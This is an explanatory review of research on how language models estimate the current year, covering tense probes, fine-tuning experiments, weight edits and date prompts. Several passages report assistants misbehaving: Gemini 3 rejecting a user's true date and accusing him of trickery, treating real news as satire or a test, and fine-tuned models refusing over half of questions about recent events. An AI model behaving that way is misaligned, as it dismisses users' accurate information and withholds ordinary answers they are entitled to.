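| OLMo 2 1B | Dec 2023 | Oct 2018 | 2023 | Jan 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Dec 2023 | Sept 2018 | 2024 | Jan 2029 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Dec 2023 | Nov 2020 | 2022 | Apr 2023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Dec 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | Apr 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | Apr 2023 |
| **Average error** | | **2.71 years** | **0.85 years** | **0.75 years** |

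The associative current year clearly indicates the end of the training data better than perplexity does. The comparison somewhat understates perplexity's accuracy, though, because Cheng and colleagues meant to date a model's version of Wikipedia, not its newest text. The March 2020 estimate for the first five models matches the Wikipedia copy in their training data, but it counts as a six-month error here.

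The models are also an easy test, because their data all end in either 2020 or 2023. Guessing 2023 for every model would be off by only 1.15 years on average, not much worse than the associative current year. The measure does reliably separate the two groups, with the five older models switching tense at 2019 or 2020 and the eight newer ones between 2021 and 2024.

A stricter test would use models whose cutoffs are spread over many years. For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models in the same way, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. If verb tense tracks the end of the training data, the associative current year should rise by about a year from each model to the next.

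The worst estimate in the table is the month-level one for OLMo 2 7B, January 2029. By that measure the model treats all of 2028 as past, although its data end in December 2023 and the year-only prompt gives 2024. This estimate accounts for more than half of the total month-level error, and without it the average error would fall from nine months to under five. Van Adrichem and colleagues don't explain the result. The prompt's word order may contribute, since English writers put the month before the year. The threshold is also unstable when the two totals are close, which may add to the error.

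Adding a month to the prompt moved the switch into a later calendar year in 12 of the 13 models. Pythia 1B, for example, treats 2020 as present when the prompt names only the year, but treats every month of 2020 as past. This may be because people often write plans and forecasts about a whole year, whereas a sentence that names a month is more likely to report something that happened in it.

Eight of the models switch tense one or two years before the year their data end. This fits the slow build-up of text about each year, because people writing about 2022 in 2021 or 2022 mostly used the future or present tense.

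### Why tense stays close to the cutoff

Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the source of the associative current year by counting how often years and verbs appear together in OLMo 2's pretraining data. One count included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. A broader count included any sentence with both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then applied the same definition to the counts as to the models.

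| Source of the estimate | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of years and verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

All four estimates moved to later years between stage 1 and stage 2. Within each stage, the models' estimates were fairly stable, staying between 2020 and 2022 in stage 1 and between 2023 and 2024 in stage 2. The stage 2 estimates persisted through post-training. The estimates from counts moved by four and six years, but the models' estimates moved by only two, perhaps because the models retained some of what they had learned in stage 1.

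The researchers also measured how closely the models' tense probabilities matched the counts across all years from 1950 to 2050. The cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions match more closely, was 0.12 to 0.42 lower than for a baseline that used each tense's overall frequency but ignored the year. This is good evidence that the associative current year follows the pretraining data. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the text in the two stages also differs in other ways, including quality.

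The associative current year depends on the balance of tenses within each year's text. The total amount of that text is largely irrelevant, because the prompt already names the year. The most frequent years in these data are 2008 and 2010, more than a decade before the verbs switch tense. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 sentences beginning "In 2008 there", of which 95% continue in the past tense, and 500 beginning "In 2022 there", of which 45% do. Training pushes the model towards 95% and 45%, and the twentyfold difference in volume affects neither figure. This is why the associative current year can stay near the cutoff while the Wikipedia version a model predicts best lags by years.

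### The year a model names

To measure the declarative current year, van Adrichem and colleagues wrote ten direct prompts in two forms. Base models received text to continue, such as "Today, the year is", and fine-tuned models received questions or instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?". They took the model's most likely answer to each prompt, averaged the ten years and rounded the result. The table also gives the standard deviation across prompts and the average probability the model gave its answer.

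| Version of OLMo 2 | Declarative current year | Standard deviation | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, after stage 1 | 2015 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| 7B, after stage 1 | 2016 | 3.7 | 5.0% |
| 1B, after stage 2 | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% |
| 7B, after stage 2 | 2016 | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| 1B, fine-tuned by the Allen Institute | 2023 | 0.0 | 60.0% |
| 7B, fine-tuned by the Allen Institute | 2023 | 0.0 | 52.5% |
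| 1B, fine-tuned by the researchers as a control | 2023 | 0.0 | 47.5% |
| 1B, fine-tuned without years | 2021 | 0.0 | 19.0% |

The base models' averages, between 2011 and 2016, deserve little weight. Nine answers of 2016 and one of 1966 would produce the mean of 2011 and standard deviation of 15.0 reported for the 1B model after stage 2, so a single prompt may explain why this model differs from the 7B model. Some prompts also don't require the current year. For example, "Write a story. Story: The year is" could reasonably continue with 1943 or 2150.

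Even a clear prompt such as "Today, the year is" contains no year, so the model's prediction of the next word draws on sentences written in 2009, 2015 and 2022 alike, as it does for undated statements about an office holder. The tense task avoids this problem. Mixing years in this way would tend to produce an answer some years before the cutoff, and a low probability for any one year, as the table shows.

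Fine-tuning could make the model's answer consistent by teaching it to respond to questions, or by showing it many examples that mention 2023. The version of OLMo 2 1B fine-tuned on data without years helps separate these effects. It answered 2021 to every prompt that produced a year, so training on instructions is enough to make the answer consistent. But the control answered 2023, and the probability of its answer was more than twice as high.

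It is unclear where the answer 2021 comes from, since it matches neither the most frequent year in the pretraining data nor the base model's answers. It may come from old ChatGPT replies in the pretraining data, as may gpt-oss-120b's self-reported cutoff, but no experiment has tested this.

The eight models fine-tuned on shifted years had shifts ranging from −35 to +200, which moved 2023 to target years between 1988 and 2223. Seven named the target year exactly, and the eighth was one year off. Changing the years in the fine-tuning data therefore changes the year a model names. It remains uncertain whether this effect comes from the overall frequency of years or from a small number of examples that state the current date, because the shift changed both.

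### Tracing the two answers inside a model

For the tense task, van Adrichem and colleagues searched the activations of OLMo 2 7B for a single direction that controls the choice of verb. They ran the model on two prompts, such as "In 1850, there" and "In 3100, there", and replaced the part of the first prompt's activations that lay along the direction with the corresponding part from the second:

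h_new = h_base + [u · (h_source − h_base)] u

Here h_base and h_source are the activations for the two prompts, and u is a direction of length 1. The search method, distributed alignment search, adjusts u on thousands of such pairs until the swap changes the verb as often as it should.

The researchers found directions that worked in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. The same procedure failed completely in a model with random parameters, so it depends on something learned in training. Swapping in activations from phrases without a number, such as "In Amsterdam, there", had no effect in most layers, but succeeded up to 46% of the time in a few. Writing the prompt in capitals weakened the effect, with success rates of 74% at layer 4 and 39% at layer 22.

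The tested years ran from 1000 to 4000, most of them centuries from the present. A direction that encoded only the rough size of a number could therefore do well. Ordinary numbers taken from sums also worked, which suggests that this happens in the early layers. The experiment shows that one direction can separate past from future, but not that it marks a boundary at 2023 or 2024.

The direction might also act on tense without representing the present. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found directions for past, present and future tense in Qwen 7B and used them to change the tense of the model's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed another risk, that an optimised swap may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use and so create a variable instead of locating an existing one.

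A cruder experiment is somewhat reassuring on this point because it doesn't use an optimised direction. The researchers set the output of one type of component to zero in five consecutive layers at a time, for a single token, and measured how much the probabilities of the tenses changed. They changed most when the researchers did this in early layers at the year and in later layers at the last word of the prompt. This suggests that the model first uses the year to determine whether the past tense is appropriate, then passes the result to the position where it chooses a verb. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this to the way models recall facts, with the year as the subject and the tense as its attribute.

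They applied the same knockouts to the direct question in four forms: "What is the current year?", "What is the date today?", "Current year:" and "Date today:". They used ten sets of examples with each form to prompt an answer, and measured changes in the probability of the first three digits. Results were similar within each form, but the tokens and layers that mattered most differed between forms. The first token often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first token regardless of its meaning, so a knockout there can disrupt almost any task.

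The failure to find a consistent pathway is weaker evidence than the success with tense. The first three digits only show whether the answer stays in the 2020s, so the test can't identify which components favor 2023 over 2021. The paper also doesn't specify whether it used the base or the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B. If it was the base model, the researchers were looking for the source of a consistent answer in a model that didn't yet give one.

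### Two notions of the present, or two tasks?

Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that these models have two distinct notions of the current year. A more cautious reading is that the experiments compare two different tasks. In the tense task, the prompt supplies a year and the model only has to classify it, while the direct question requires the model to produce the year. Even a model with a single stored value for the current year would need different computations for the two tasks.

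Research on *circuits*, the sets of components that carry out a task inside a model, supports this caution. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that paraphrased prompts for the same task trigger circuits with little overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants from four tasks and found that a circuit discovered on one variant often failed on another. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), similar information took a different route through GPT-2 Small when two names in a sentence swapped places, but this doesn't imply that the model has two notions of the task.

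Other results point towards more sharing. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads, which move information between tokens. On average, 73% of the heads relevant to a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that models almost always fail at sums written in words unless they use the same circuit as for sums in digits. Some overlap of this kind would be likely if tense and the direct question drew on one notion of the present, and the knockouts were too coarse to rule out such overlap.

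The training history is better evidence that the two measures are separate. By the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 1B had an associative current year of 2023, but its answers to direct prompts were still scattered. Fine-tuning then settled the declarative year but barely changed the associative year, and later attempts to change one usually failed to change the other. Both could end up near 2023 without a shared source, because the pretraining and fine-tuning data come from about the same time.

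A model doesn't seem to have one sense of the present that guides everything it writes. It can switch tense at the right year and still name an Olympic host from several Games earlier. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 about 18 recurring events and positions, such as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct at the end of their training data for only 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and an invented one for 15%. The fine-tuned models refused 54% of the prompts.

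A related test replaced the year in the tense prompt with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models preferred the past tense for every event, including those of 2026 and 2028. Several prompts were ambiguous, which limits what this result shows. The 2028 prompt mentions the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, which also hosted them in 1932 and 1984, and the prompts for the 2016 and 2024 American elections are identical. Also, text that begins with "During" and an event usually describes something that has already happened.

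The results best fit a model that has no single record of the current year. Its verbs reflect how writers discuss each year, its direct answers reflect the fine-tuning examples, and its facts reflect whichever statements were most common. The experiments may not justify calling the first two "notions". Researchers could help clarify this with other tasks that depend on the present, such as asking a base model to complete "Someone born in 1990 is now" and checking whether the age implies the associative year, the declarative year or neither.

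### How far the results extend

The evidence about origins and mechanisms comes from two sizes of one model family, and the search for a tense direction covered only the 7B model. Larger models may connect the two measures better, since they can use the same piece of information in more ways. This is hard to test in commercial systems without access to next-word probabilities, preferably from a base model.

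Informal checks suggest that larger assistants also have trouble placing themselves in time. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini on questions that name a month without a year. People normally take this to mean the most recent such month, but the models did not. Asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, for example, one assistant answered "Yes". The post includes few systematic tests, and a model might treat such an odd question as a riddle, so this is only a hint that assistants don't apply the current date unless something prompts them to.

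In *AI Roundtable Debate*, a demonstration by the software company Opper, six models debated the current year. Five chose 2024, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5 chose 2026 and cited an internal system date. This is a single anecdote, and the models could influence one another, but it illustrates why any test of a deployed assistant needs to distinguish a date supplied in the prompt from one inferred from training. GPT-5 may have had the date in its prompt, in which case its answer doesn't show what year it would have inferred without it.

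## Can a model's sense of the present be corrected?

A model's sense of the present can be corrected only in part. Putting the date in the prompt often corrects the year a model names, but it usually has much less effect on the model's verb tenses, and some assistants have treated a correct date as fiction. Editing a model's parameters can change either the named year or the tenses, but no published method reliably changes both. A model that isn't given the date can still make a reasonable guess if it allows for the time that has passed since its training data ended.

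### Assistants that rejected the date

The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access a day early, and the model rejected his statement that the year was 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pretraining data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could look up current information.

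Two months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had asked Nano Banana, a Google image model, about the main events of December 2024. It replied that this date was in the future, although its documented knowledge cutoff was June 2025. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite both incidents as examples of the harm a wrong sense of the date can do. Willison's case is more surprising because the model's training data should have covered December 2024.

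Gemini 3 could be confused about the present even when it had the date and search results. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, Jeff Kaufman describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model gave a reasonable answer, but its visible reasoning suggested that the news reports it had found were "alternate reality or satire", partly because they were dated 2026. On another question, its reasoning cited the prompt's date, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, reports similar reasoning from the model, which treated 2025 as the setting of a fictional scenario while editing a newsletter about real events.

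Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the main harm was wasted time and computation. But these are all anecdotes that people published because the replies were strange, so they show that the problem exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Tracing the confusion to fine-tuning

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, published by Google DeepMind in June 2026, measured this problem by giving models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model then checked whether each answer, or the reasoning behind it, expressed doubt that the year was really 2026. Gemini 3 Flash showed this date confusion after its supervised fine-tuning, but OLMo 3, a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not.

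To find the cause, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the replies. The confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the replies, but not with the replies in OLMo's own data, which other companies' models had written. The replies must therefore have made the difference.

For 734 of the prompts, Gemini's reply, OLMo's reply or both mentioned a date. Using Gemini's replies for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion, and the reverse combination removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's other replies had almost no effect. To fix the problem, developers may therefore need to add examples of a model handling recent dates well, not just remove the bad examples.

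The experiment covers one model and one task, so other assistants may differ. A reader of the Google DeepMind post informally compared two of Google's open Gemma models with Qwen3.5 27B and found that the Gemma models' responses expressed doubt about dates, though not much more than Qwen's did. The main result agrees with the evidence from OLMo 2 that fine-tuning data determine which year a model outputs.

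### Naming a year in the prompt

Developers usually tell a model the date in a *system prompt*, instructions that come before the user's messages. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether this changes both the declarative current year, which is the year a model names, and the associative current year, which is the year at which it stops using the past tense. Their prompts read "The current year is" followed by a year, and they tested every year from 1900 to 2250. They compared two versions of OLMo 2 1B, one of which had been fine-tuned with a system prompt of this kind.

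| Version of OLMo 2 1B | Named the target year | Average error in the named year | Changed tense at the target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a system prompt | 94.6% | 0.45 years | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned without one | 50.7% | 6.82 years | 1.4% |

The system prompt in the fine-tuning data always gave the year as 2023, yet the model learned to use other years as well. Its verbs hardly responded. The figure of 1.7% corresponds to six target years, and all six must lie between 2019 and 2030, because the associative current year never left that range. The prompt therefore succeeded only for targets close to where the verbs already changed tense. (A separate table in the paper gives 94.0% and 2.0%, a difference of only two target years and one.)

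The results for other models vary widely.

| Model | Named the target year | Changed tense at the target year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
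| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting can't reliably shift the associative current year. The table supports this, but it also shows that prompting can sometimes shift tense. Qwen3.5 27B changed tense at exactly the right year for 187 of the 351 targets, and two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, matched the target more often in their verb tense than in the year they named.

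Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemma 3 27B output the target year far less often than the 12B version. The scoring may explain some of the low figures in the first column. Each trial's year is a rounded average over ten prompts, so one answer that is six years off makes the trial count as a failure.

### Changing the parameters

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to change OLMo 2 1B itself, using three methods and eight target years. One method was the fine-tuning on shifted years. The other two were *weight edits*, which make a small, targeted change to a model's parameters. ROME, which edits a single fact, changed the model's completion of "The current year is". MEMIT, which edits many associations at once, changed the tense that follows phrases such as "In 2030 they". Each cell in the table gives the year the model named, then the year at which its verbs changed tense.

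| Target year | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the named year | Edit to verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
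| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed the measure it targeted and left the other nearly unchanged. The tense edit came within six years of every target, but its training examples covered 80% of the years between the old and new current year. This is closer to teaching the model the correct tense year by year than to moving a single internal date. The paper reports each edit separately. An obvious next test would be to apply both to the same model, or to combine the tense edit with a date in the system prompt.

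Fine-tuning on shifted years came closest to moving both measures. For the targets 2029 and 2041, both the named year and the tense were within a year of the target. To check the verbs more thoroughly, van Adrichem and colleagues calculated a cross-entropy over all the years from 1900 to 2250:

ACE = −(1/351) × Σ ln p_y(correct tense)

The correct tense is past for every year before the target, and present or future from the target onward. A perfect model would score 0, and one that gave each option a 50% probability for every year would score 0.69. The tense edits scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The two near-successes scored 0.81 and 1.24, worse than the 50% model, so they must have favoured the wrong tense for many other years. The associative current year doesn't reflect these errors because it depends only on the first change of tense.

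Under that definition, a partial success may also look like a failure. The model with the target 2223 first changed tense in 2022, but its cross-entropy was only 0.31. If it had given the past tense a probability of 10% for every year from 2022 to 2222, it would have scored at least 1.3, so it must have given the past tense substantial probability for much of that period. The first change of tense may have stayed at 2022 because shifting the data by 200 years moved text about 1900 to 2023 to the years 2100 to 2223, which would leave few examples between 2022 and 2100 to move it.

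Fine-tuning for the target years 2029, 2041 and 2058 moved the model's boundary between past and future tense later, but fine-tuning for the four targets before 2023 left it at 2020. The amount of text about each year may explain this difference. The pretraining data contain a great deal of past-tense text about 1995 and little text about 2035, so teaching the model to treat 2035 as past contradicts much less of the data than teaching it to treat 1995 as future. No experiment has tested this explanation.

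### Asking a model to forget recent years

Researchers sometimes want the opposite correction, a model that behaves as if its knowledge ended earlier than it did. For example, a model that predicts share prices from 2015 may simply remember them, which makes its forecasts look better than they are. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether a prompt with an earlier cutoff can prevent this. They used three kinds of question:

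- **Facts that changed.** With a cutoff in 2022, the US president should be Joe Biden.
- **Words that changed meaning.** With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- **Consequences of later events.** With a cutoff in 2018, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them until 2021.

Across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the prompts succeeded on about 82.5% of the facts and 70.0% of the words, but only 19.2% of the consequences. The models could suppress a later fact when asked about it directly, but were much worse at suppressing its effects on something else.

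The score for words is less impressive than it looks. Gao and colleagues measured how similar each definition was to the old and new meanings, and calculated

s = similarity to old meaning / (similarity to old meaning + similarity to new meaning)

Any increase in s counted as a success, however small, so a prompt that changed the definitions at random would succeed about half the time. The other two tests used multiple-choice questions with one answer for each of the two cutoffs, so the model never had to produce the older answer itself.

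Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better on consequences. The table averages the results for two versions of the prompt.

| Model | Facts | Words | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 71% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89% | 59% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 57% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 72% | 17% |

A later study, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tested two recall-based prompts, Self-Recall and Question-Recall. They outperformed direct answers and step-by-step prompting on three existing benchmarks, with the largest gains on consequences. Using Self-Recall before Question-Recall worked best across a range of simulated cutoffs.

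A model that passes these tests still has the later knowledge in its parameters. A correct answer about the Olympics doesn't guarantee that a share-price forecast is free of hindsight, because that knowledge could influence the forecast without appearing in the answer.

### Estimating the date without being told

A model that receives no date shouldn't assume that the present is the last period it knows about. Developers need time to train, test and release a model, and people then use it for months or years. A better estimate is

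current date ≈ effective cutoff + delay until release + time in use

If a model is released ten months after its cutoff and used evenly over the next eighteen months, the average date of use is 10 + 9 = 19 months after the cutoff. A model that always gives its cutoff as the current date will then be 19 months behind on average. One that adds 19 months to its cutoff will be off by 4.5 months on average and by nine at most.

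Gemini 3 fits these assumptions fairly well. Llamaha, a third-party checklist of AI models, lists its training cutoff as January 2025, about ten months before its release. Counting from the end of January, people would use the model from the end of November 2025 to the end of May 2027, with an average date of use at the end of August 2026. A given conversation would have a 6% chance of taking place in 2025, a 67% chance in 2026 and a 28% chance in 2027. It would have no chance of taking place in 2024, the year Kaufman thought Gemini assumed by default.

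The delay varies a lot between models.

| Model | End of training data | Release | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | September 2022 | July 2023 | 10 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | August 2025 | 14 months |
| Gemini 3 | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 months |
| Grok 4.3 | December 2025 | April 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 months |

The dates for Grok 4.3 also come from Llamaha, and developers' documentation would be a better source for both Grok and Gemini. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the delay between cutoff and release is clearly not always ten months. If a model is released two months after its cutoff and used for the same eighteen months, the average time since the cutoff during use drops to 11 months. Use is also unlikely to be spread evenly over that period, since many people switch when a newer model appears.

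The table measures the delay from the stated cutoff, but a model judging by its own knowledge would start from its effective cutoff. For gpt-oss-120b, this change lengthens the delay from 14 months to 23, and its self-reported cutoff would be an even worse starting point.

Dates in the conversation should then refine the estimate. If a user shares a news article from 20 months after the cutoff, the present can't be earlier than that. Under the original assumptions, it is between 20 and 28 months after the cutoff, and the average rises to 24. Kaufman's conversations with Gemini took place about 12 months after its cutoff, well within the expected period, so the date in the prompt was no reason to suspect a test.

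Developers could teach models to reason about the current date during fine-tuning. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested telling models in training that their knowledge will eventually be months out of date, and that search results will then contain unexpected information. A model taught to name one fixed year would be wrong once that year ended, so it would be better to teach it to estimate the date and say how uncertain the estimate is.

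### What a date and a search engine repair

Some developers supply the date automatically. Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API in August 2025, and it answered correctly. It did so again after he added his own system prompt, which indicates that OpenAI was supplying the date in a separate, hidden one. A model that uses the date can name the year, calculate someone's age and work out how long ago its training data ended.

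That last calculation also requires the right cutoff. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that GPT-5.4's built-in prompt gives the current date and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. One user got news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. The reports are unconfirmed, but they show how a model given the current date could still be wrong by a year about the age of its knowledge.

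A date can also help a model choose between facts it has already learned. For example, adding the words "as of year 2022" raised Llama 2's score for that year. But a date can't supply facts from after the training data ends, so naming 2026 in the question didn't help Llama 2 identify that year's Paris Saint-Germain coach.

Search can fill this gap if the model runs a search, finds an up-to-date page and accepts the information on it. Kaufman's examples show that the last step can be difficult, though Gemini usually managed it. The first step may be harder to ensure, because a model has no obvious reason to look up something it already has an answer for, such as the safety threshold for lead.

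Giving a model the current date or search results doesn't change its parameters. The old facts and tense associations remain in the next conversation and can affect any answer for which the prompt doesn't provide more current information.
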